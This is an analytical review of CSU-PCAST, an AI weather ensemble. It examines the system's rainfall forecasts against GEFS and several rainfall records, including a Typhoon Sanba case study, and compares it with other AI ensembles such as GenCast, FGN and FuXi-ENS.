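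*Continental evaluation of GPM IMERG V07B precipitation on a sub-daily scale* (Xiong, Tang and Yang, 2025) compared version 7 of IMERG with hourly ground observations over land in the United States, western Europe and East Asia. (J. Xiong, the lead author, is not Tianyi Xiong of the CSU-PCAST team.) The median error in amount was only 7% because IMERG shows rain too often but too weakly, and these two larger errors partly cancel. It performs well for moderate rain but poorly for drizzle and for rates above 5 mm an hour. Its accuracy is lowest between 2 and 5 p.m.

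### Whether IMERG's errors explain the drizzle in GEFS

CSU-PCAST's advantage over GEFS lasts longest for light rain, which GEFS forecasts about twice as often as IMERG records it. If IMERG misses much of the light rain that falls, GEFS could be more accurate than its scores suggest.

Over tropical oceans, IMERG shows rain in 67 of every 100 places where the radars show it. Those 67 make up 79% of IMERG's rainy places, so its total is 67 ÷ 0.79, or about 85. IMERG thus has rain roughly 15% less often than the radars. The shortfall is 18% at high latitudes and 3% in the midlatitudes. If the tropical ratio also held for six-hour periods, an ensemble with rain twice as often as IMERG would have it 2 × 0.85 = 1.7 times as often as the radars. Over land in the three regions that J. Xiong's team studied, IMERG has rain too often, so GEFS's excess there would be larger against ground observations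 than against IMERG.

Most of the drizzle in GEFS is therefore probably a real fault. The very lightest rain is less certain, because IMERG records no rate below 0.03 mm an hour. Six hours of drizzle at 0.02 mm an hour would add up to 0.12 mm, enough to pass the lowest threshold in the global test, but IMERG would show a dry period. The radar comparison used the same minimum rate, so it can't show how often this happens.

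Conclusions about rainfall amounts may depend on the record. Over tropical oceans, a forecast can be wetter than IMERG and still be too dry, so some of the apparent excess rain in GEFS may be rain that IMERG missed. CSU-PCAST has presumably learned to reproduce some of this underestimate. The errors it learned may not match those in the table exactly, because in June 2014 NASA changed the satellite it uses for calibration, and about 16 of the network's 21 training years came before the change.

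### Rain from a physics model and rain from radar

The rainfall in ERA5 comes from a physics model. ECMWF starts short forecasts from ERA5's analyses and adds up the rain they produce (Lavers, 2023, *An improved estimate of daily precipitation from the ERA5 reanalysis*). Observations of wind, temperature and moisture shape the starting state, but the model's approximations of clouds determine how much rain it produces.

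These approximations work best for large winter storms. *An evaluation of ERA5 precipitation for climate monitoring*, a 2022 study led by Lavers, compared ERA5 with daily measurements at 5,637 stations from 2001 to 2020. Random errors were smallest outside the tropics in winter, and errors were largest in the tropics. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) compared large tropical storm systems in ERA5 with satellite data. The storms in ERA5 were well located and moved realistically, but they had too much light rain and too little heavy rain.

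GEFS shares this tendency, so it would probably score better against ERA5 than against IMERG. Switching to ERA5 could therefore replace one unfair comparison with another. Xiong and Chen noted in 2025 that Google DeepMind had left ERA5 rain out of the main evaluation of GenCast, its AI ensemble, because of doubts about the data's quality.

Stage IV combines weather radar with rain gauges over the contiguous United States. A radar sends out pulses and estimates rain from the strength of the echoes, and gauges help correct the amounts. Radar estimates are less accurate far from the radar, where the beam is higher above the ground, and in mountains, which block the beam. Melting snow also gives a misleadingly strong echo. Watters and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using only readings within 75 km of a radar and well below the melting level, which isn't possible for a record that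 covers the whole country.

Stage IV is the most neutral of the three records for this comparison because neither CSU-PCAST nor GEFS was trained on it. However, Xiong and Chen don't estimate its error, and it isn't fully independent of IMERG, since both use gauges over land.

### Swapping the training record

Xiong and Chen trained another version of CSU-PCAST on ERA5 rainfall and left its other settings unchanged. They started both versions from GFS analyses, ran forecasts for 2023 and scored the ensemble means against IMERG with the critical success index. The version trained on IMERG scored higher across thresholds from 0.1 to 20 mm. The version trained on ERA5 performed about as well as GEFS, and in many cases slightly better.

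Invented scores can show how this experiment divides CSU-PCAST's lead over GEFS. Suppose GEFS scores 0.30, the ERA5-trained version 0.32 and the IMERG-trained version 0.38. The total lead is 0.08. The ERA5-trained version achieves 0.02 of this without training on IMERG, so learning to reproduce IMERG can't explain that part. The other 0.06 comes from the choice of training record.

That larger part has two possible sources. IMERG may be a better guide to real rain than ERA5, in which case the network learned more about rain. The network may instead have learned IMERG's errors. Either would raise the score against IMERG, so a test against IMERG alone cannot tell them apart. Xiong and Chen therefore describe the result as a measure of consistency with IMERG.

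The researchers also take the ERA5-trained version's results as a sign that the network's design helps whichever rainfall record it is trained on. The experiment supports this only weakly. That version's margin over GEFS is slight, and it is measured by the critical success index of ensemble means, which can favour an ensemble whose members are too alike. The experiment doesn't include the CRPS or the Brier score, the two measures on which CSU-PCAST's lead over GEFS lasts longest.

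The 2025 version of the manuscript describes a related experiment with an earlier model and only one month of forecasts, January 2023. The researchers trained a version of that model on ERA5 and scored it against ERA5. It did marginally worse than GEFS on every measure when it started from GFS analyses, and slightly better on every measure when it started from ERA5. Starting from ERA5 gave it an unfair advantage, because ERA5's rain comes from forecasts that start from ERA5's own analyses. The model therefore began with the same errors as the record used to score it.

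Together, the experiments that started from GFS analyses give three of four possible combinations:

| Training record | Scored against IMERG | Scored against ERA5 |
|---|---|---|
| IMERG | Generally ahead of GEFS | Not reported |
| ERA5 | Level with GEFS or slightly ahead | Marginally behind GEFS (January 2023 only) |

The ERA5-trained version didn't beat GEFS when both were scored against ERA5, so training on the record used for scoring doesn't guarantee a lead. But GEFS is at less of a disadvantage against ERA5, which also comes from a physics model, than against IMERG, so the result doesn't rule out that training on IMERG improves scores against IMERG.

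Xiong and Chen could fill the empty cell without training anything new, by scoring their existing 2023 forecasts against ERA5. Because ERA5's errors should favour GEFS, a lead over GEFS would be strong evidence for CSU-PCAST, while a loss would be harder to interpret.

### A score that gives credit for near misses

Xiong and Chen checked the forecasts against Stage IV using the critical success index and the fractions skill score. The latter compares how much of a small neighbourhood gets rain above a threshold in the forecast and in Stage IV, so a forecast that puts a storm slightly in the wrong place still gets some credit.

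Take a row of seven grid points and a neighbourhood, or window, three points wide. Rain exceeds the threshold at point 5, but the forecast has it at point 4:

| Grid point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed above threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast above threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Observed fraction in window | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
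| Forecast fraction in window | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

With *F* for the forecast fraction at each point and *O* for the observed fraction, the score is

FSS = 1 − Σ(F − O)² / (ΣF² + ΣO²).

The fractions differ by 1/3 at points 3 and 6, so the top of the ratio is 2/9. The bottom is 3/9 + 3/9 = 6/9. The score is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67, where 1 is perfect. The critical success index for the same forecast is zero, because no point is a hit. If the forecast placed the storm two points away, the fractions skill score would fall to 0.33, and at three points it would be zero.

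The window is usually a square on the map. Xiong and Chen describe theirs as a nine-cell window. If that means nine cells along each side, it covers about 250 kilometres from north to south, and a forecast can put a storm well out of place and still get credit.

### The check over the United States

Xiong and Chen compared the 2023 ensemble means of CSU-PCAST and GEFS with Stage IV at six-hour rainfall thresholds of 1, 5, 10 and 20 mm. At 1 mm, CSU-PCAST generally scored below GEFS on both measures over most of the 15 days. At 5 mm, it did worse at short lead times but matched or slightly beat GEFS after about days 6 to 7. At 10 and 20 mm, the differences were close to zero, and CSU-PCAST was ahead only for brief periods.

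This result is worse than the one from the global test against IMERG. At 5 mm, the pattern over time is also almost the opposite, with CSU-PCAST falling behind over the United States in the first days, when it does best globally.

Small errors in the position of storms don't seem to explain why CSU-PCAST trailed GEFS. If CSU-PCAST had put the right amount of rain slightly out of place more often than GEFS, it should have caught up on the fractions skill score, which tolerates such errors. But at 1 mm it trailed on that score too.

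The heavier thresholds matter more to an American dam operator, and the two systems are about equal at those thresholds. A forecast that equals GEFS and takes 15 minutes to compute could still be useful, but the first-week advantage in the global scores isn't a reason to expect better forecasts at a particular US reservoir. The check also didn't cover the probabilities from the 30 members, which such an operator would use most, because it scored only the members' average.

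### What could explain the US result

The US check differs from the global tests in more than one way:

| Test, all for 2023 | Region | Scored against | What was scored | CSU-PCAST against GEFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Globe | IMERG | Members | Ahead in the first days |
| Latitude test | Midlatitudes | IMERG | Members | Ahead in the first days |
| Training-record test | Globe | IMERG | Ensemble mean | Generally ahead |
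| US check | Contiguous United States | Stage IV | Ensemble mean | Behind at 1 mm, mixed above |

Scoring the ensemble mean could have raised GEFS's score at the 1 mm threshold. Suppose 12 of 30 members forecast 2 mm and the rest forecast none. The mean is 0.8 mm, which counts as a forecast of no rain. If the other 18 members each forecast 0.5 mm of drizzle instead, the mean rises to 1.1 mm and counts as a forecast of rain, although only the same 12 members exceed 1 mm. Extra forecasts of rain can raise the critical success index even when most of them are wrong, as they can in the global test.

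Using ensemble means would have helped GEFS in the same way in the training-record test, but CSU-PCAST was ahead there, so ensemble means alone can't explain the US result.

The remaining possible explanations are the region and the scoring record, which changed together. The contiguous United States covers only about 1.6% of the Earth's surface, so CSU-PCAST could do poorly there and still lead the global average. Its early lead in the midlatitudes makes a general weakness at US latitudes unlikely, but that average includes both hemispheres and large areas of ocean, so a problem specific to North America could easily go unnoticed. A year of weather over such a small area also contains fewer independent storms, so chance affects the US scores more than the global ones.

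The scoring record could explain the result if CSU-PCAST learned IMERG's errors over the United States. This would hurt its scores most at short lead times, as happened at 5 mm. Forecasts are fairly accurate in the first days, so a consistent difference between two records can make up much of the measured error. By the second week, the forecast's own errors are so large that the choice of record matters less. However, a weakness in CSU-PCAST's early forecasts over North America could produce the same pattern.

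Smoothing in CSU-PCAST's rain maps is a weaker explanation. It mainly lowers peaks, so it should affect the results most at 10 and 20 mm, but the clearest loss is at 1 mm. The maps do have less sharp detail than those of GEFS, and Xiong and Chen suggest that this contributes to CSU-PCAST's underestimates of heavy rain.

Scoring the same US forecasts against IMERG would help show whether the result depends on the region or the rainfall record. If CSU-PCAST then scored better than GEFS, the difference between IMERG and Stage IV would be the main cause of its weaker result against Stage IV. If it still scored worse, the cause would more likely be the forecasts themselves. Scoring individual members against Stage IV would then show how much the averaging affects the result. Xiong and Chen report neither test.

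Scoring IMERG against Stage IV, as if IMERG were a forecast, would also be useful. A network that reproduced IMERG perfectly could do no better than that score. *Performance Evaluation of IMERG GPM Products during Tropical Storm Imelda* (2021) compared the two records for a single storm, which dropped more than 500 mm of rain over about 6,000 square kilometres of Texas in September 2019. A comparison for CSU-PCAST would have to cover a full year and use the system's grid spacing and thresholds.

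Xiong and Chen list better rainfall forecasts over the contiguous United States as their first priority for future work, ahead of general corrections for bias and spread. If the network has learned IMERG's errors, further training of the rain branch on Stage IV could help, at least within the United States. But if the main problem is the network's forecasts of wind and moisture over North America, new rainfall data would not fix it.

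## Heavy rain: Typhoon Sanba and the loss of sharp detail

Because a yearly average includes few disasters, Xiong and Chen also looked closely at Sanba, a storm that flooded parts of southern China in October 2023. According to the Hong Kong Observatory's *Overview of Tropical Cyclone in October 2023*, Sanba formed over the South China Sea on the afternoon of 17 October, drifted into the gulf between Vietnam and Hainan island, and stayed there until 20 October. Xiong and Chen call it a typhoon, but its winds peaked at 85 km/h, which is only tropical-storm strength.

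Sanba's damage came from rain. Beihai, a coastal city in the Guangxi region, received 780.3 mm in 24 hours, a record for Guangxi. The floods there and in Guangdong and Hainan affected more than 2.13 million people and left at least four dead or missing.

### A forecast that started before the storm formed

The test uses forecasts from a single start time, 06 UTC (2 p.m. in Hong Kong) on 14 October, about three days before Sanba formed. Xiong and Chen totalled the rain over the 72 hours from 06 UTC on 17 October, which they count as lead days 3 to 5. CSU-PCAST and GEFS therefore had to predict that a storm would form, where it would go and how much rain it would bring.

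The test region measures roughly 900 by 1,000 kilometres and has 1,353 grid points. It covers the Chinese coast, Hainan, northern Vietnam and a good deal of sea. The threshold is 50 mm in 72 hours, or about 4 mm every six hours, which is low for a storm like this. In IMERG, 713 of the points (52.7%) exceeded it. Scores at this threshold therefore measure how well a forecast outlined the wet area, but are a poor measure of how well it predicted the downpours that caused the worst flooding.

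| Measure | Perfect value | CSU-PCAST | GEFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions skill score, 50 mm | 1 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
| Spatial correlation with IMERG | 1 | 0.468 | 0.071 |
| Error in the region's total rain | 0% | −65.6% | −52.6% |
| Brier score, 50 mm | 0 | 0.252 | 0.299 |

The Brier score measures the accuracy of the ensemble's probabilities, while the other figures are averages of individual members' scores. On the fractions skill score, which gives credit for near misses, the gap between the two systems' median members was smaller than the gap between their averages. CSU-PCAST had fewer very poor members.

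The two systems differ most clearly in correlation, which measures how well the wetter parts of the forecast map match those of the IMERG map. The correlation for GEFS is close to zero, so its members almost entirely failed to show which parts of the region would be wettest. CSU-PCAST did much better at this but missed more of the rain. Its members produced about 34% of the observed regional average rainfall, compared with about 47% for GEFS.

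Both results are possible because correlation ignores the overall amount. Take four districts and two invented forecasts:

| | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | District 4 | Error in total | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 20 mm | 60 mm | 100 mm | 140 mm | | |
| Forecast A | 5 mm | 15 mm | 25 mm | 35 mm | −75% | 1 |
| Forecast B | 40 mm | 30 mm | 60 mm | 30 mm | −50% | 0 |

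Forecast A predicts a quarter of the actual rain everywhere, so its pattern is exactly right. Forecast B predicts twice as much rain as A, but in a useless pattern. If A were always too low by the same factor, a forecaster could multiply it by four and get a perfect map, but scaling B would not fix its pattern.

CSU-PCAST's shortfall is probably less regular. Over the whole of 2023, it forecast 10 and 20 mm in six hours too rarely, but its shortfall was smaller than GEFS's, whereas for Sanba it was larger. A correction based on the yearly figures would therefore have left much of Sanba's rain missing from the forecast. A mismatch between rainfall records can't explain the shortfall either, because CSU-PCAST was too dry compared with IMERG, the same record it was trained on.

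### A flat forecast would have scored slightly better

Xiong and Chen compare CSU-PCAST only with GEFS, but their figures also allow a comparison with a forecast that needs no weather model. A forecast that gave every point a 50% chance of exceeding 50 mm would score 0.5² = 0.25 at each point, whether or not the point exceeded the threshold, so its Brier score for the region would be exactly 0.25. CSU-PCAST's unrounded score is 0.2518, which is better than GEFS's score but slightly worse than this constant forecast's.

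The fractions skill score gives a similar result. A map with more than 50 mm at every point would be right at 52.7% of them. If each point is its own neighbourhood, that map scores

1 − 0.473/(1 + 0.527) = 0.69,

and wider neighbourhoods would raise the score. The average members of both systems score well below that.

These trivial forecasts benefit from hindsight, though. They do well because the region and dates were exceptionally wet, which nobody knew on 14 October. If the usual chance of 50 mm in three days were 10%, a forecaster who relied on past records would have given 10% everywhere and scored

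0.527 × 0.9² + 0.473 × 0.1² = 0.43.

Both systems did far better than that, so their forecasts contained a real warning of heavy rain. But they lacked enough detail about where the 50 mm line would run to improve on a coin toss.

### What one storm can establish

Sanba shows that a CSU-PCAST forecast made a few days ahead can miss two thirds of the rain in a major flood. One storm can't show how often that happens, or whether CSU-PCAST usually places tropical rain better than GEFS. The 30 members aren't independent tests, because they all start from the same analysis and share any error in it. Scoring the forecasts that started every six hours from 12 to 16 October would show whether the large gap in correlation was due to chance.

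Choosing a case because it was extreme also distorts the comparison. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) explains that scoring forecasts only when an extreme occurs favours systems that predict extremes often, because their false alarms on other days are not counted. GEFS gave the higher average probability of 50 mm in the Sanba region, so choosing a wet event should have helped GEFS, if anything. This makes CSU-PCAST's better Brier score a little more impressive.

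Case studies of the same event can also give different results. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies of AI and physics-based forecasts. For the storm that froze Texas in February 2021, one of those studies found that the AI model Aurora became less accurate than the US physics-based model as lead time grew to a week. Another found that the AI models Pangu-Weather and GraphCast beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast at several lead times.

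### Weak edges and missing peaks

The year-long forecasts give broader evidence that the system struggles with intense rain. Xiong and Chen measured the rainfall gradient, which is how sharply rain changes from one grid point to the next. Suppose five points in a row have 0, 0, 20, 0 and 0 mm of rain. The changes between neighbours add up to 40 mm. Smoothing the rain to 0, 5, 10, 5 and 0 mm keeps the same total but halves the peak to 10 mm and the sum of the changes to 20 mm.

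Averaged over lead times, the forecasts for 2023 compare with IMERG as follows:

| Share of the IMERG value | CSU-PCAST | GEFS |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | 39% | 60% |
| 95th percentile of the gradient | 44% | 65% |
| Area with steep gradients | 55% | 86% |

A gradient counts as steep if it is steeper than 90% of the gradients in IMERG at the same time. By this measure, about 5.5% of points in CSU-PCAST and about 8.6% in GEFS have steep gradients. Both systems also have weaker gradients per millimetre of rain than IMERG, so a shortage of rain doesn't fully explain why their rain fields are smoother.

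GEFS keeps more detail even though its forecasts came on a half-degree grid, and interpolating them to a finer grid can't add any. Neither system should necessarily reach 100%, because random errors in the satellite estimates exaggerate the differences in rainfall between neighbouring points, and a good forecast wouldn't reproduce those errors. But this applies equally to both systems, so it doesn't explain why CSU-PCAST's figures are lower.

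Xiong and Chen also compared rainfall amounts regardless of location. They ranked all the forecast amounts and all the IMERG amounts, then compared values at the same rank. Both systems underestimated the largest amounts. CSU-PCAST was closer to IMERG than GEFS was across most of the range, especially for moderate to high amounts.

A system can produce smoother maps and still forecast rainfall amounts more accurately. A row of 0, 10, 20, 10 and 0 mm is smoother than one of 0, 15, 0, 15 and 0 mm, because its changes add up to 40 mm instead of 60, yet it has the higher peak. The amounts may matter more than the edges of the rain area to a dam operator with a large catchment. But if a forecast spreads a cloudburst over neighbouring valleys, the rain it predicts for a town on a small river may stay below the flood threshold.

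Xiong and Chen suggest that smoothing may also contribute to low regional totals in extreme events. Simple blurring would explain little of this, because it spreads rain out without removing it, and most of the rain would still fall within a region 1,000 kilometres wide. The forecasts missed two thirds of Sanba's rain, so they must have produced too little or placed much of it outside the region. GEFS had sharper maps and still missed more than half, so much of the shortfall in both is probably due to the difficulty of forecasting a storm that hadn't yet formed.

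### Why training favours smooth rain

As Xiong and Chen note, training for a low average error can favour smooth maps. A misplaced storm counts as two errors, so a network that can't locate the storm can reduce its expected error by predicting a weaker, wider storm.

The training score for CSU-PCAST should limit this effect because it rewards differences between members, but only if the network can turn its random numbers into different storms. Suppose a place has a 40% chance of 100 mm of rain and a 60% chance of none. Members drawn independently with those probabilities would have an average fair CRPS of 24 mm. If the network can't vary its members, the score is simply the size of the error. Forecasting the average outcome, 40 mm, then gives an expected error of 48 mm, while forecasting zero gives 40 mm, so training would lead the network to predict no rain.

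CSU-PCAST's members do vary, but too little. A weaker version of the same pull could make its heavy rain too light as well as too smooth. Because the noise response was frozen, the rain branch could do little to counteract this. This explanation follows from the formula but hasn't been tested. The obvious test would be to retrain the rain branch with an adjustable noise response.

The score is also calculated separately at each grid point, so it can't detect unrealistic spatial patterns. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on only one of two neighbouring points, each equally likely. In a good ensemble, half the members have rain at only the first point and half at only the second. In a bad ensemble, rain at one point is independent of rain at the other, so a quarter of the members have rain at both points and a quarter have none. Both ensembles have 20 mm in half their members at each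 point, so their expected scores are identical.

Scoring the average of the two points as well reveals the difference between the ensembles. The true average is always 10 mm. Every member of the good ensemble has that average, so the ensemble scores zero. In the bad ensemble, a member's average may be 0, 10 or 20 mm, which gives an expected fair CRPS of 1.25 mm. The multi-scale loss that Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel developed at ECMWF applies this principle to global maps. It would reward CSU-PCAST's rain branch for producing coherent storms, although it can't supply information about where they will be.

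### Adding detail afterwards

Other groups keep the smooth forecast and train a second network to add the missing detail. *Skillful High-Resolution Ensemble Precipitation Forecasting with an Integrated Deep Learning Framework* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) splits rainfall into a broad average and a fine residual. One network estimates the average on a quarter-degree grid. A diffusion model then generates the residual on a grid five times finer, with points about 5.5 kilometres apart.

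To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real rainfall maps in many small steps, and the network learns to remove it. The trained model can then start from pure noise and produce a new, sharp map that fits the weather conditions it receives. Different noise gives a different map, and He and colleagues use this to make 11 members.

Their system learned fine detail from a Chinese record that combines data from 30,000 to 40,000 ground stations with radar and satellite data. In a heavy-rain case in southern China, its rainfall output was closer to the observed distribution than ERA5's. That case started from ERA5 weather data, so it tests the added detail, not a forecast several days ahead. The group also ran real-time forecasts up to five days ahead from ECMWF data and reports good results on the critical success index.

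Their network couldn't use CSU-PCAST's output directly, because it needs weather data at 13 pressure levels and CSU-PCAST forecasts only eight. A retrained version could give a more realistic range of peaks within a storm. It would correct the shortfall in Sanba's total rainfall only if it had also learned CSU-PCAST's tendency to underestimate rainfall.

*Bridging Global AI Models and Local Extremes* (Dandan Chen, 2026) describes a correction for GraphCast that combines its forecasts with recent rainfall observations. (Haonan Chen, who leads the CSU-PCAST group, is a different researcher.) For rain of at least 10 mm in southern China, the correction doubled the critical success index six hours ahead. Up to about 12 hours ahead, it relied mainly on extending recent rainfall patterns, which would be of little use for a storm due in three days.

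Physics-based models can also supply the detail. Messori and colleagues cite a study of the July 2023 floods in northern China in which a regional physics model took the surrounding weather from Pangu-Weather instead of the US GFS. It gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days using GFS. This arrangement relies on AI for the large-scale flow, which CSU-PCAST forecasts less well than GEFS does, so another AI model would suit it better.

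Adding detail doesn't always restore the highest rainfall amounts. Messori and colleagues also describe a system that refined FuXi's rainfall forecasts to a one-kilometre grid over China. It outperformed ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, but both underestimated the most intense rain.

### Rain heavier than anything in the training data

A network learns from past weather, so it is unclear whether it can forecast rain heavier than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*. They averaged rain over a 100-kilometre square around the city and used ERA5 as the truth because the AI models were trained on it.

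| Dubai, highest 12-hour rainfall | Amount |
|---|---|
| Earlier record in ERA5, 1979–2021 | 33 mm |
| The 2024 storm in ERA5 | 60 mm |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | 55 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | about 41 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | about 25 mm |

GraphCast forecast far more rain for Dubai than any recorded there in its training data. Sun and colleagues argue that it had learned from similar storms in other regions, which they call translocation. The training data included many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers also found that GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai responds to conditions across much of the globe. They didn't retrain GraphCast without those other storms, so the explanation remains an inference.

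Experiments with tropical cyclones support this. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun et al. removed all Category 3 to 5 storms from an AI model's training data, and the model then failed to forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had trained on strong storms in other basins.

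AI models can also underpredict extremes similar to those in their training data. Sun and colleagues picked the five wettest storms of a similar type from 2020 to 2023, each with 90 mm or more in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm. Rarity may be part of the reason, but Sun and colleagues conclude that blurring explains much of the five-day shortfall. With the same training data, FuXi's Dubai forecast rose from 25 to 44 mm as the lead time fell from five days to one.

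Researchers disagree about how AI compares with physics-based models on such events. Messori and colleagues judge the evidence on extreme rain to be mixed, and find that physics-based models generally still do better on record-breaking events. For the July 2021 rain in Henan, which broke China's hourly record, GraphCast was better than ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast at predicting the timing and location, but worse at predicting the total amount. Similarly, CSU-PCAST and GEFS were each better at different aspects of the Sanba forecast.

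The largest study supporting physics-based models, a global test by Zhang and colleagues, covers heat, cold and wind but not rain. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object to its method because an AI model trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, which is bound to be less extreme than a single physics run. They instead compared ensembles on record heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2, an AI ensemble from Google. *Beyond the record* (2026) also disputes the claim that AI generally fails when weather exceeds past extremes.

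Heat covers wide areas and varies smoothly, so those results may not carry over to rain. Biegert and colleagues included rain, in 24-hour totals for 2020. They converted each model's single forecasts into probabilities, based on what had happened after higher and lower forecasts. This conversion corrects the amount, so a model that always predicts 30 mm when 60 mm falls is not penalized. Across rain, temperature, wind and pressure, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative about extremes than ECMWF's high-resolution forecast in most settings, and raising the threshold to record levels barely changed the ranking.

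That result measures what forecasts could offer after an ideal correction, since Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same year they scored. Their grid points were also 1.5 degrees apart, too far to represent a local cloudburst. Still, the result suggests why the studies disagree. An AI model can be good at identifying when and where extreme rain is likely while predicting amounts that are much too low, so a study's conclusion depends on whether it tests timing and location or amounts.

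None of these studies included CSU-PCAST. Its training data from 1998 to 2018 cover the whole globe and include many tropical storms stronger than Sanba, so a lack of comparable examples probably did not cause the dry forecast. Running CSU-PCAST again from 16 and 17 October would help identify the cause. If the missing rain returned as the storm took shape in the starting analysis, the main problem was predicting Sanba's formation. If the forecasts stayed far too dry, the problem would more likely be how the network predicts rain from a storm.

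## Other AI rainfall ensembles, in tests and in daily use

Xiong and Chen compare CSU-PCAST with only one other ensemble, GEFS. In the introduction to their 2025 manuscript, they also said that the system outperformed ECMWF's ensemble, but they dropped that statement in the revision. GEFS isn't the strongest ensemble available for comparison. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) rank ECMWF's ensemble first among the medium-range forecasts that weather services run, and several AI ensembles have since outscored it on most measures of wind, temperature and pressure. Xiong and Chen name two of these AI systems, GenCast and FuXi-ENS, but don't test CSU-PCAST against either.

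### How the rivals make their members

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model that produces a weather map for every 12 hours of the forecast by refining random noise. Its ensemble members also start from slightly different states, which Price and colleagues take from a small ensemble of analyses that accompanies ERA5.

CSU-PCAST starts all its members from one analysis, which may be why they are too alike. Price and colleagues tried starting GenCast's members from one analysis too. Its scores barely changed, and it still had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble in 97% of comparisons. But from about the third day, its members differed somewhat less than they should have. They measured spread in wind, temperature, humidity and pressure, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about rain.

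FGN, a later model from the same company, had enough spread even though all its members started from one state. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which Google runs as WeatherNext 2. For the variables the paper shows, the ratio of spread to error stays very close to 1 at all lead times. The test is lenient in the first days because the analyses that supply the starting states also serve as the truth, which hides any error in them. This matters less by the second week, when the ratio is still close to 1. A single starting state is therefore not enough to explain why CSU-PCAST is underdispersive.

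FGN's 56 ensemble members differ for two reasons. First, Google trained four networks separately, and each produces 14 members. Where the training data leave the forecast uncertain, the networks' forecasts differ, which widens the ensemble's spread. Second, random numbers change the scale and shift of the features within each network, much as they do in CSU-PCAST.

FGN draws 32 random numbers for each member at each step and applies them to the whole globe. CSU-PCAST draws about 259,000, one for each point on a 360 by 720 map, and AIFS-CRPS also uses separate noise for each location. Alet and colleagues think that having so few numbers helps FGN because it can't change the weather in one place without also changing it elsewhere, so the easiest way for the network to lower its training score is to learn which changes belong together.

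This matters when adding up rain over a catchment, because FGN, like CSU-PCAST, was trained with a score calculated separately at each grid point. Alet and colleagues checked FGN's spatial patterns by averaging its forecasts over areas between 120 and 3,828 kilometres wide. FGN's CRPS was 8.7% better than GenCast's on these averages, compared with 6.5% at single points. They didn't test a version of FGN with separate noise for each location, so they haven't shown that the shared noise improves the spatial patterns, though it plausibly does. Some of FGN's humidity maps also contain a faint honeycomb pattern, which the researchers suspect comes from restricting the noise too much.

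FuXi-ENS, built at Fudan University, comes from the same line of work as FuXi, the model that CSU-PCAST's design follows. In *FuXi-ENS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2024) divide the forecasting between two networks. The first takes the current weather and produces a range of plausible values for every variable at every point. The system draws a state from those ranges, and the second network uses it to forecast the next six hours. The system repeats this process at every step, so the size of the random changes depends on the weather, and an unsettled region can receive larger changes than a calm one.

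Zhong and colleagues point out that GenCast needs 20 rounds of refinement for each 12-hour step. A 15-day member therefore takes 30 × 20 = 600 rounds, whereas FuXi-ENS, FGN and CSU-PCAST each take 60 six-hour steps. Their reported times for one member are:

| System | Time for one 15-day member | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| FuXi-ENS | about 10 seconds | Nvidia A100 |
| FGN | just under 1 minute | Google TPU v5p |
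| CSU-PCAST | about 1.5 minutes | Nvidia H100 |
| AIFS-CRPS, quarter-degree grid | about 4 minutes | Nvidia A100 |
| GenCast | about 8 minutes | Google TPU v5 |

The systems ran on different chips, and the AIFS-CRPS time includes reading and writing files, so small differences in time mean little. But CSU-PCAST's speed is typical of AI ensembles.

In NeuralGCM, Google Research's hybrid model, a conventional physics solver calculates how air moves, and a neural network estimates the effects of clouds and other processes too small for the grid. Random changes to the model make the ensemble members differ.

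### What their rainfall tests found

The best-known results for most of these systems leave out rain. GenCast had a significantly lower CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble in 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. None of those combinations involved rain, because of the doubts about ERA5's rainfall. FuXi-ENS beat ECMWF's ensemble in 98.1% of 360 combinations for 2018, which covered six pressure, temperature and wind variables at 60 lead times each.

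Price and colleagues published preliminary rainfall results for 2019, comparing 50 GenCast members with ECMWF's 50 on 12-hour and 24-hour totals. Besides the CRPS and root-mean-square error, they used SEEPS, a score that sorts forecasts and observations into dry, light rain or heavy rain and penalises mismatches. GenCast did better more often than not, and its rank histogram was much flatter, which means the spread of its members better reflected the uncertainty in the rainfall forecast.

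The researchers also averaged the 12-hour rainfall totals over areas of different sizes, along with temperature, wind and pressure at the surface. GenCast clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble, often by a wider margin over larger areas. Scores for area averages are closer to what a dam operator needs than scores at single points.

ERA5 is an imperfect standard for comparing rainfall forecasts from GenCast and ECMWF's ensemble. GenCast was trained on ERA5 rainfall, while ECMWF's ensemble may share some faults of the older ECMWF model that produced ERA5. It is hard to say which benefits more.

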